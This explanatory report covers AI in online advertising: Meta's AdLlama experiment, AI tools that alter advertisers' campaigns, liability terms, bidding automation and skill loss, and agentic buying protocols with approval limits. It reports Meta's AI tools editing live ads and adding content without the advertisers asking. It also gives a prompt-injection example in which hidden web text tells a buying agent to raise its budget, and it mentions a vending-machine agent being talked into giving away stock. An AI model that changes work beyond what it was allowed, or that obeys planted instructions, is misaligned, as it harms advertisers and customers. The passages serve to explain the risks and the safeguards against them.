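Advertisers with AdLlama had a click rate of roughly 3.3%, compared with 3.1% for those without it, a relative increase of 6.7%. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to 13%, so the gain could be anywhere from negligible to very large. The number of impressions did not change. Advertisers with AdLlama also created more variations, an average of 19.9 each compared with 16.8, but did not create more advertisements.

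The rise in variations makes the main result harder to interpret. AdLlama may have written better sentences, or advertisers may have accepted more of its suggestions, giving the delivery software more texts to choose from. The difference doesn't matter to an advertiser, but only the first explanation would show that the model had learned to write better.

Both groups had an AI model and could still write their own texts. The experiment therefore shows that training on clicks improved Meta's tool, but not that the tool writes better than people do. All the researchers worked at Meta at the time.

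### What the extra clicks are worth

Jiang and colleagues call the result a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, but they did not measure sales. They acknowledge that they used clicks as a stand-in for purchases, which were too rare and erratic to train on.

More clicks can fail to produce more sales. Suppose 1,000 people see the retailer's old text, 31 click, and 4% of those buy, which makes 1.24 sales. A livelier text gets 33 clicks, but most of the extra visitors are only curious, and 3.7% of all the visitors buy. Sales fall slightly, to 1.22. Even if sales had risen, some of the buyers might have bought the boots anyway, as eBay's frequent customers did.

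Advertisers could also lose much of the gain through the auction. If the retailer will pay $1 for a click, its effective bid per impression is 3.1 cents with the old model's text and 3.3 cents with the new model's. The retailer has an advantage while its rivals use the old model. Once they all have the new one, every advertiser's effective bid rises by the same proportion, so the price of an impression rises and the price of a click stays about the same. Meta would then collect most of the benefit. The experiment gave AdLlama to only some advertisers, so it didn't measure what happens when all of them have it.

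The training formula also has no term for truth. If "waterproof" gets more clicks than "water-resistant", the reward model will tend to score it higher, even if the boots are only water-resistant. In the experiment, the main protection against false text was that an advertiser had to select each text before it was shown.

### Comparisons with human-made advertisements

Some experiments outside Meta do compare AI-generated marketing images with human-made ones. In *The Power of Generative Marketing*, Hartmann, Exner and Domdey (2025) had people rate thousands of images and found that the best image generators could beat human-made pictures on quality and realism. They also tested banner advertisements over more than 173,000 impressions, and the AI-generated banners got up to 50% more clicks per impression than a professional stock photo. The 50% figure is for the most successful banner, however,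 and the best of several usually looks better than it really is, because luck helped to put it first. A stock photo is also easier to beat than a picture taken for the campaign.

Using AI to generate an advertisement from scratch may work better than using it to modify an existing one. In *The Impact of Visual Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness* (2025), Lee, Todri and colleagues found that advertisements created by AI outperformed those made by human experts, but that human-made advertisements modified by AI did not. If this holds generally, Meta's practice of modifying finished advertisements with AI is the less promising use of the technology. The researchers also found that telling people AI was involved made the advertisements less effective.

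How much a language model helps with advertising text depends largely on who is writing. Chen and Chan (2024), in *Large Language Model in Creative Work*, asked people to write advertisements with a language model and measured the clicks. Non-experts did better when they wrote their own draft and used the model for feedback. Letting the model write the draft brought no significant benefit, and it made experts' advertisements worse, apparently because the experts stuck too closely to its text.

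Meta labels advertisements that its own AI tools have created or significantly edited, but the "AI info" label can appear inside the advertisement's menu (Meta, 2025). Few people open that menu, so the label probably harms advertisers less than a prominent notice would, but it also informs fewer people.

### How many advertisers use the tools

Zuckerberg said in October 2026 that nine million small businesses were using at least one of Meta's AI creative tools. The figure measures how widely the tools have spread but not how many advertisements they produce, since a florist that once accepted a suggested headline and a shop that generates every video may each count as one business.

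Meta has given a dollar figure only for its video generation tools, whose combined revenue run rate it put at $10 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025. That is about 5% of the $200 billion annual run rate of its advertising revenue one quarter earlier. The $10 billion presumably represents spending on advertisements made with the tools, not extra revenue that the tools brought in.

Large brands appear more reluctant. Hayley Owen, a media director at the agency Deutsch, told Marketing Brew that she had encouraged clients to test Meta's creative tools but had yet to find an interested one. Edwards said most of his clients worried about the legal risks of using generated images without disclosing it. Another agency founder, Daniel Johnson, used AI-generated creative but made it with other companies' software because Meta's tools consistently performed worse in his tests. A handful of agencies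 can't represent the whole market, but their doubts fit Meta's choice to count small businesses.

### Changes that advertisers did not request

Some advertisers have used the tools without deciding to. The outdoor retailer REI ran an Instagram advertisement showing a bicycle with two handlebars. REI said Meta had "auto-enrolled" it in an AI feature, according to The Next Web's *Meta is pushing brands onto its AI ad tools*, which relays reporting by Business Insider. The marketer Abigail Hogue photographed a Valentine's Day campaign herself, but Meta's AI garbled the text and warped the products. Friends accused her of posting "AI slop". She asked for a refund and was still waiting weeks later.

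Other mistakes were only suggestions, which an advertiser can reject before customers see them. Meta proposed turning one client's pajama dress into a shirt and trousers, and adding men to an advertisement for a women's networking group in Montana.

The problem continued into the autumn of 2026. Agencies told Adweek that Meta's tools were adding links, translating text and generating images in live campaigns without a request (Rijo, 2026, *Meta makes advertisers solely responsible for its AI ad edits*). One agency, Exverus, pulled running advertisements to remove the changes.

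A performance report won't reveal this kind of error. If the strange bicycle makes people stop and click, the advertisement looks more successful. The advertiser finds out from a customer who complains or by looking at the finished advertisement, which may differ from one viewer to the next.

Owen compared the search for newly activated features to a game of Whac-A-Mole. Meta says that advertisers can switch off individual features in Ads Manager at any time, and that since March 2026 its system has saved an advertiser's choice to opt out of AI creative and applied that choice to new campaigns. Adweek's report came seven months after that change, so either the saved preference doesn't cover every feature or many advertisers never set it.

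Owen also worried that refusing too many suggestions would hurt her clients' results, so she felt pressure to accept minor ones, such as changes in contrast. Meta's spokesperson, Alisha Swinteck, denied that there was any penalty for opting out. Owen cannot easily check this, because comparing campaigns with and without the features would mix any penalty with the effect of the features themselves.

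### Who answers for a false claim

Suppose the retailer's text calls its boots water-resistant, Meta's software changes this to "fully waterproof", and a customer's boots leak. American law generally holds a company responsible for false advertising in its name, even if it did not mean to deceive anyone. The Federal Trade Commission expects advertisers to have evidence for a factual claim before they make it, so the retailer would need evidence that the boots are fully waterproof even though software wrote the claim.

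Whether the retailer could recover its losses from Meta depends largely on their contract. Meta's generative AI terms, dated May 2024, make advertisers "solely responsible" for judging whether the AI output they use or post is accurate and suitable. Meta's *Get Started with the Generative AI Features on Marketing API* (2025) also tells advertisers to preview AI creative before publishing it, and gives no warranty of accuracy.

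These rules assume that the advertiser chose to use AI. A retailer that didn't know a feature was on could argue that it never used or posted the output. Meta tried to close this gap with new commercial terms that made advertisers solely responsible for whatever its AI features create or change, including features that Meta itself switches on. Businesses would have accepted the terms by continuing to use Meta's products.

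Meta planned to introduce the terms on October 30, 2026, but postponed them to November 20 after publishers complained (Rijo, 2026, *Meta delays its AI terms to November 20*). In early November it paused them indefinitely, according to Search Engine Journal's *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20*. The publishers mostly objected to another part of the terms, which would let Meta's software copy material from businesses' websites, so the pause is weak evidence that Meta has changed its mind about liability for AI.

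National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms* objects that the clause puts the risk on the party least able to see how the model behaves. Meta built the model and could test it for false claims across millions of advertisements. But the retailer knows whether its boots are waterproof and Meta may not, which is a reason to make the retailer check any text it has the chance to see. That reason does not apply when Meta changes the text after the retailer has approved it.

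Meta's terms for customer-service chatbots go further, requiring a business to cover Meta's legal costs for claims that arise from the chatbot's use. If a retailer's chatbot promises a refund that the retailer doesn't offer, the retailer may have to answer the customer's claim and also pay for Meta's defense.

A contract between Meta and the retailer doesn't stop the customer from suing Meta. American law usually protects platforms from liability for content that somebody else created, but the protection is less certain when the platform's own software helped write it. In 2024 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss a suit by the mining magnate Andrew Forrest over fraudulent Facebook advertisements that used his image, partly because Meta's advertising tools might have contributed to the advertisements' content. The ruling let the case continue but did not find Meta liable.

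### Small firms and large catalogs

The tools could make the biggest difference to a firm that can't afford a photographer. Suppose a bakery spends $300 on advertisements, which bring in $450 of extra profit before that cost. It gains $150, but a $500 photo shoot would turn the gain into a $350 loss. If it used a free generated picture that worked 20% less well, the advertisements would still bring in $360, for a gain of $60. A company with a $1 million campaign might save $50,000 on production, or 5% of its budget, but it would risk a much more valuable reputation.

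A small firm also has few advertisements to check. The advertisers in Meta's experiment each created about 20 variations in ten weeks, or two a week. The 6.7% improvement came with an approval step in place. The bakery's owner can read two sentences a week and will notice if one wrongly calls the bread gluten-free, so the platform saves her very little time by changing her advertisements without asking.

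Approval becomes harder with a large catalog. Expansión's *De Google a los agentes de IA* (2026) reports that Meta's case for AI-made versions includes the example of a shop with 10,000 products that needs pictures, text and video for different audiences. With five versions of each product, someone would have to check 50,000 advertisements. At ten seconds each, that would take about 139 hours, and each new batch would need checking too. Such a shop could approve a list of facts about each product and forbid the software to claim anything else, much as Google lets advertisers ban terms in AI Max. It would still need to check a sample of the finished advertisements, because a list of permitted facts doesn't prevent errors in the pictures, such as a second handlebar.

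## Advertisers' skills and dependence after handing over bidding

Suppose the shoe retailer has let Google's software set its bids for eight years and now wants to stop. It could go back to setting bids by hand on Google, which mostly requires knowledge, or move its money to another company, if there is a rival worth moving to.

An advertiser can be locked in to a platform without losing its bidding skills. When RC Williams's agency stopped using Advantage+ in 2024, its staff could still build campaigns by hand, but they kept buying ads from Meta. Lost skill is a different problem, which a retailer whose staff have forgotten how to bid might solve within a week by hiring an agency.

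### The cost of leaving

Google still offers manual bidding in search campaigns, although it has withdrawn Enhanced CPC, the option between manual and automated bidding. Performance Max has no manual bids, so the retailer would first have to rebuild those campaigns as ordinary search and shopping campaigns. Meta offers less manual control to return to, because its software calculates an effective bid for each person even when the advertiser picks the audience and placements.

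The retailer then needs a bid for each keyword. A sensible bid is the value of a sale, $60, times the chance that a click leads to a sale. The retailer can estimate that chance from its own records, but for most keywords the estimate will be poor. If a keyword has brought 40 clicks and two sales, the measured chance is 5% and the bid is $3. With so few sales, the true chance could be from 0.6% to 17%, so the right bid could be from about 40 cents to $10. Google's software has the same two sales to work from, but it can also use the searcher's device and city and results from the retailer's other campaigns.

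The retailer also does not know what it would have had to bid to win the auctions it lost, because its reports show prices only for the clicks it won. A person choosing a bid needs to know how many more clicks a higher bid would bring. Google offers simulators that estimate this, but by using them the retailer would depend on Google for the figures it needs to replace Google's software. It could instead raise some bids for a few weeks and count the extra clicks.

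If the retailer moves to a rival platform, it can upload a list of past buyers from the order records it owns, but it can't take Google's record of who saw its advertisements and ignored them, or the model that Google trained on that record. The real-time data export that Judge Mehta declined to order would not have included the model.

A rival without that history has to learn by spending the retailer's money. Suppose the retailer spends $10,000 a month with Google and gets 200 sales, at an advertising cost of $50 per sale, and each sale is worth $60 to it before that cost. It then moves the money to a rival whose sales cost $80 each in the first month and $45 after that. In the first month it gets 125 sales and is $4,500 worse off than if it had stayed. After that it gets about 22 more sales a month than it would with Google, worth about $1,330, so it needs almost three and a half more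 months to recover the loss. Moving pays off within half a year, but a marketing manager who has to explain the first month's loss may prefer not to try.

The retailer can reduce the risk by moving a tenth of its budget first, though a small trial takes longer to produce a clear result. The new platform may already have a record of the retailer's sales, because many shops advertise with both Google and Meta and have both companies' code on their sites.

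These numbers are invented, and no one seems to have published measurements of real advertisers' switching costs. Costs like these could explain why Google can raise search prices without losing customers, but the simpler explanation that most people search on Google fits equally well.

### Bainbridge's argument about skill

The general argument that automation can erode skill predates online advertising. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made it in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about people who supervise automated industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave operators to watch the system and take over when it fails. Skills fade without use, so operators who have spent years watching may be beginners again when they have to take over. The situation is also likely to be unusual and so require more skill than normal.

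People can't keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens for much more than half an hour. Bainbridge also worried that later supervisors would lack the experience of the first ones, who had learned the job by doing it by hand.

She also noted that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it. Target CPA hides rising prices in this way, because it stays on target by buying fewer conversions.

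Part of Bainbridge's argument is weaker for advertising than for a chemical plant. A plant operator may have only minutes to find the right action, whereas an advertiser can usually pause a campaign and lose a day's sales at worst. The clothing maker whose money Meta's software wasted in April 2023 only had to notice the problem, which didn't require being good at bidding. Bainbridge's points about attention, and about judging a system one has never operated by hand, apply to advertising much better.

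### Evidence on skill

There is little evidence that marketers have lost skill, and most of it comes from remarks by agency executives. Nadja Bellan-White, chief executive of the agency M+C Saatchi, told a Digiday conference that "we've forgotten to train our young people the way we were trained", but she was talking about agency work in general, not bidding. In Digiday's *As agencies push agentic media future*, Slavi Samardzija of the agency group Stagwell says that teams working with AI need a "disproportionately larger number of senior people" to guide it. If agencies hire fewer juniors as a result, they will eventually run short of experienced people, which was Bainbridge's worry.

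Employment figures can't show whether handing over bidding has made people less skilled at it. Digiday's *IAB Tech Lab accelerates push to make agentic AI more practical* mentions "cutback after cutback" in staff but gives no numbers. Even exact numbers would be hard to interpret, because agencies also cut jobs when they merge or lose clients. An agency that employs fewer people to set bids may need fewer, and those who remain may be as skilled as before.

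Most experiments on marketers and automated tools have not measured whether marketers lose skills by relying on the tools. Chen and Chan found that experts wrote worse advertisements when they started from a language model's draft, but they did not test how well people could still write without it. Nobody appears to have published a test of lost bidding skill, which would take the software away from buyers who had relied on it for years and compare their bids with those of people who had kept bidding by hand.

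Such a test would also need a realistic baseline, because some of the skill that automation might have destroyed was probably never common. Even when advertisers set bids by hand, some updated only their top keywords, and eBay's published results prompted no visible rise in testing.

### Small firms and skills that have moved

Automation also brought in advertisers who had never had such skill. A bakery owner with $300 to spend was unlikely to learn keyword bidding. Arthur Querou, who runs Vibe, a self-serve platform for buying advertisements on streaming television, says small businesses use its AI connections because they "have limited resources". AdExchanger's *How Does Agentic Buying Work In CTV?* reports his claim that more than 1,000 brands have adopted them. His explanation is plausible, though he sells the service.

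Defenders of automation usually argue that, at larger advertisers, the skilled work has moved to goals, data and testing. Someone has to decide whether the software should count revenue or profit, make sure it receives the right sales data, and occasionally run a regional test. These decisions can easily matter more than any single bid, as with the boots and sandals that had the same price but different margins.

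Whether an advertiser gains from handing over bidding depends on what its staff learn. Someone who can design a regional test for Google can also design one for Meta. Knowing which features Meta switched on last month is useful too, as the agencies that keep looking for them have found, but it does not help on other platforms. If staff mostly learn platform-specific skills, the advertiser becomes more dependent on the platform as they improve.

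At InterMedia, an agency that buys mostly streaming television, senior vice president David Nyurenberg says expertise used to mean knowing which buttons to push and now means "being judicious about what changes to make". His colleague Sydney Brower usually checks the AI's changes in each buying platform's own dashboard before she approves them. Someone who had never worked in those dashboards would find the changes harder to check.

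### Agents that work for the advertiser

In most of these cases, the bidding software belongs to the company selling the advertising. An advertiser could also use its own AI agent, which is software, usually built on a language model, that splits a goal into steps and uses other programs to carry them out. One agent could run campaigns on Google, Meta and Amazon, keep a single record of the results, and work through each platform's menus so that staff don't have to learn them. This might reduce lock-in and make lost skill less of a problem, but it could also give staff even less practice.

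Many agents operate other companies' software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024. The application gets a list of available operations from a remote system, calls one, and receives a structured answer, according to *Explaining MCP* (Rijo, 2026).

Meta now runs a system of this kind for its advertising accounts. At first, advertisers could connect assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. In July, Meta opened the system to any developer with a Meta app (Levitan and Patel, 2026, *Meta's ads MCP server is now available for developers*). The shoe retailer can ask an assistant for a winter boot campaign at $100 a day, and the assistant can choose the audience and goal, set the budget and add the picture without anyone opening Meta's own software. According to Meta's *Ads MCP Server* (2026), the assistant can also set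 up A/B tests and lift tests, which could help advertisers who don't know how to run them.

The assistant operates Meta's controls, but Meta still runs the bidding. In Digiday's *Meta opens its ad ecosystem to third-party AI tools*, EMARKETER analyst Jacob Bourne calls the connection "a subtle lock-in move" because it keeps advertisers attached to Meta even when they work in other companies' tools. He may be right, but PPC Land's *Meta opens its ad system to Claude and ChatGPT* notes that one agent could, in principle, work across every platform that offers a similar connection.

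### Two standards for dealing with sellers

MCP gives an agent a way to call a program but doesn't define what an advertising order should contain. Six companies, including Scope3, Yahoo and PubMatic, launched the Ad Context Protocol (AdCP) in October 2025 to fill that gap. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining agentic AI*, says it defines nine core tasks, covering areas such as finding advertising space, creating a campaign and managing creative. Magnite (2026), a company that sells advertising space for publishers, explains how a purchase is meant to work. For the shoe retailer, it would go roughly like this:

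1. The retailer's staff write a brief, such as $20,000 of streaming television advertising for people who hike.
2. The retailer's agent turns the brief into a structured request.
3. A seller's agent matches the request to audiences and advertising space.
4. When both sides agree, the seller puts the campaign into its ordinary delivery software.

The agents agree on a package in advance instead of bidding for each impression.

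IAB Tech Lab, the standards body behind OpenRTB, has a rival set of protocols called the Agentic Advertising Management Protocols (AAMP). The first part sets rules for running an agent's code inside auction systems, the second adapts existing standards for deals, direct orders and bids, and the third is a registry of agents that IAB Tech Lab has checked. In IAB Tech Lab's software kit for buyers, one agent divides the budget, agents below it specialize in channels such as television and mobile apps, and others research, buy and report.

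Digiday's *AdCP vs. IAB Tech Lab* says the main difference is that AdCP's standards are new and made for agents, while IAB Tech Lab's are old ones adapted to them. The two still do much the same work, and IAB Tech Lab's own chief operating officer counts 13 overlapping functions (Rijo, 2026, *AAMP and AdCP overlap on 13 functions, IAB Tech Lab COO says*).

Jochen Schlosser, chief technology officer of Adform, thinks advertisers should never have to notice which standard their platform uses, because the platform can translate. He estimates that a custom connection for deals with a selling platform takes 250 to 350 days of work, compared with 50 on a shared standard (Rijo, 2026, *Neither of ad tech's two AI agent protocols runs at scale*). Adform sells software to both buyers and sellers and would do some of that work itself, so he has reason to want a standard. But connections that take less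 work would also make it easier for an advertiser to change suppliers.

Neither standard makes an agent good at buying. Andalman, in *The AdCP Hype Problem*, argues that AdCP standardizes how an agent triggers an action but doesn't improve the quality of that action. He cites a Wall Street Journal experiment in which people persuaded an AI agent running a vending machine to give away its stock and order a live fish. Newer models may do better, and Andalman's company, Cognitiv, sells its own advertising AI. His point about the standard still holds, because a retailer can send a badly chosen audience through a working connection.

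### What agents had bought by late 2026

The agency Butler/Till published the first results. Between December 2025 and January 2026 it bought advertising for the drinks company Geloso, using an agent built on Anthropic's Claude and another run by PubMatic. People wrote the brief and approved the advertising space. Digiday's *Butler/Till's first agentic media buying tests cut media and supply chain costs* (2026) reports that supply-chain costs fell by 82%, impressions rose by 40% and the price of a thousand impressions fell by 30%.

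The last two figures are nearly the same result, because getting 40% more impressions for the same money means paying about 29% less for each one. The savings came largely from bypassing the buying platform and its fees. Lower fees alone could explain the 40% increase only if fees had previously taken about a third of the budget, close to the 29% in the ANA's 2023 audit. A person could also have found a cheaper route, although PubMatic's Harry Tong says the agent meant buyers didn't need expert knowledge of the alternatives.

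In July and August 2026, Butler/Till's agent bought a four-week audio advertising campaign for just under $10,000 directly from an agent belonging to the broadcaster iHeartMedia. Digiday's *Butler/Till extends agentic media buying tests into audio with iHeartMedia* reports that the price per thousand impressions was 42% below the client's benchmark for direct buying. It also reports that 48% of the podcast impressions were in the middle of an episode, compared with an estimated 33% in a traditional plan. Neither result was compared with a campaign that people bought at the same time. A seller also has a reason to offer good terms in a pilot that it hopes will attract more business.

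By then the agency had run pilots with a dozen clients, but in Digiday's *Why agentic media buying is becoming a client-by-client configuration job*, its chief strategy officer, Scott Ensign, said that only a low single-digit percentage of spending went through agents. In September, Magnite opened ad space from Samsung, iHeartMedia and DIRECTV to buying agents but published no volumes, as Rijo (2026) notes in *AI buying agents gain Samsung, iHeartMedia and DIRECTV ad space via Magnite*. The same month, Schlosser said that very little money was passing through either standard.

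Assistants that operate existing buying tools seem to have spread faster. InterMedia uses Claude and two other companies' software for most campaigns where it bids for space, only a few months after it started. Querou says purchases through MCP make up a large portion of spending on Vibe, but gives no figure.

The surveys don't separate these uses clearly. In an IAB survey of 360 digital video buyers in February and March 2026, the figure for AI-based deal execution and negotiation was 28%. In a Digiday survey that January, 54% of 142 people at brands and agencies said their companies did not use AI agents at all. AdExchanger's *Publishers* (2026), a column by a vendor, cites both surveys and concludes that agents mostly help people decide what to buy. Among video buyers who spend at least $50 million a year, 63% were using agents to find and assess advertising space or planned to, compared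 with 30% of smaller buyers. These percentages count companies, including those that only planned to use agents, so they don't show how much money agents control.

### Approvals and spending limits

Most AI advertising agents can only recommend an action or carry it out after a person approves it, according to Rijo's *Explaining agentic AI*. In the IAB survey, 40% of buyers said they required human approval before an agent acts.

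Kovva, a start-up whose agents connect to about 50 tools that media buyers use, requires approval for every change an agent makes inside a platform. It also keeps each agent's limits outside the agent, so an agent can't "raise its own budget limit or approve its own change", co-founder Tanja Mimica told AdExchanger (2026). Clients usually start with a daily or weekly summary and take at least three to four weeks to hand over more complex work. They remain wary of letting an agent set up a campaign with a large budget, and Mimica says she wouldn't do it either.

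Large agencies describe similar rules. Lauren Wetzel of WPP Media told Digiday that the agency requires approval thresholds and accountable people wherever an AI agent's work affects money. WPP Media also separates the AI's recommendations from the software that carries them out. Butler/Till sets different limits for each client, partly because a drug company and a brewer tolerate different risks.

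As a safeguard, campaigns that an agent creates through Meta's or X's connections start paused and spend nothing until a person or program activates them. On Meta, the assistant asks for confirmation first, according to Meta's *Ad creation and management* (2026). But the document also lists a tool that edits existing campaigns, and starting new campaigns paused doesn't prevent a bad change to one that is already running. To guard against such changes, an advertiser can use Meta's account rules, which can stop an agent from changing budgets or require approval for its actions. A cautious retailer could let the agent only read results at first and widen its permissions later.

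Meta warns developers about prompt injection, in which an agent reads a web page or document that contains hidden instructions. Suppose the retailer's agent is studying a competitor's site and finds invisible text telling it to raise the budget to $5,000 a day. The agent might ignore a spending limit that is only a sentence in its instructions, but the attempt fails if Meta's rules forbid the agent to change budgets.

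Requiring a person to approve every change is safer than requiring no approval, but it has the weakness Bainbridge described. If an agent proposes 40 changes a day and one in 200 is harmful, the reviewer will see a harmful one about once a week. After several months of sensible proposals, the reviewer may be clicking "approve" without reading. A spending limit doesn't depend on anyone's attention, but it doesn't prevent waste within the limit. Meta's faulty software in 2024, for example, stayed within its clients' daily budgets.

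### How much, but not which impression

Software that works across platforms "can manage the 'what' and the 'how much'" but not the "which impression", Ravi Patel, chief executive of SWYM.ai, told Digiday for *AI is turning ad tech into a fight for the brain* (2026). Such software can divide a budget among platforms, but Google, Meta and Amazon still pick the individual impressions on their own services.

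Even deciding how much to spend on each platform can be valuable. Suppose the retailer spends $5,000 a week with Google, which reports 100 sales, and $5,000 with Meta, which reports 125. The retailer's own records show only 180 orders from all sources, so both platforms have counted at least 45 of the same sales. An agent with access to all three sets of records can detect this overlap, while each platform's bidding software has only its own count. The agent could then run a regional test on each platform and move money to whichever brings in more per additional dollar.

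If the agent finds that Meta is spending heavily on people who already buy from the retailer, it can give Meta less money, change the goal or exclude a list of customers, but it can't see and decline individual impressions as they come up. It also needs the platform's permission to operate. Digiday reported that some advertising executives blamed account bans on their use of Claude Code, another Anthropic tool, with Meta, though nobody had confirmed a link.

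An agent also makes it easier to notice that Google's prices have risen and to set up a campaign on Bing, but it can't move Google's searchers to Bing, and the new campaign will still need a learning period.

An advertiser can keep more control on the open web, where independent buying software can accept or reject each impression by the advertiser's own rules. Under IAB Tech Lab's framework, an agent's code could also run inside the auction system, where decisions must be made within 100 milliseconds, although the host system may reject the changes the code requests. However, less than a quarter of US programmatic ad spending goes outside search and social media, according to IAB's figures.
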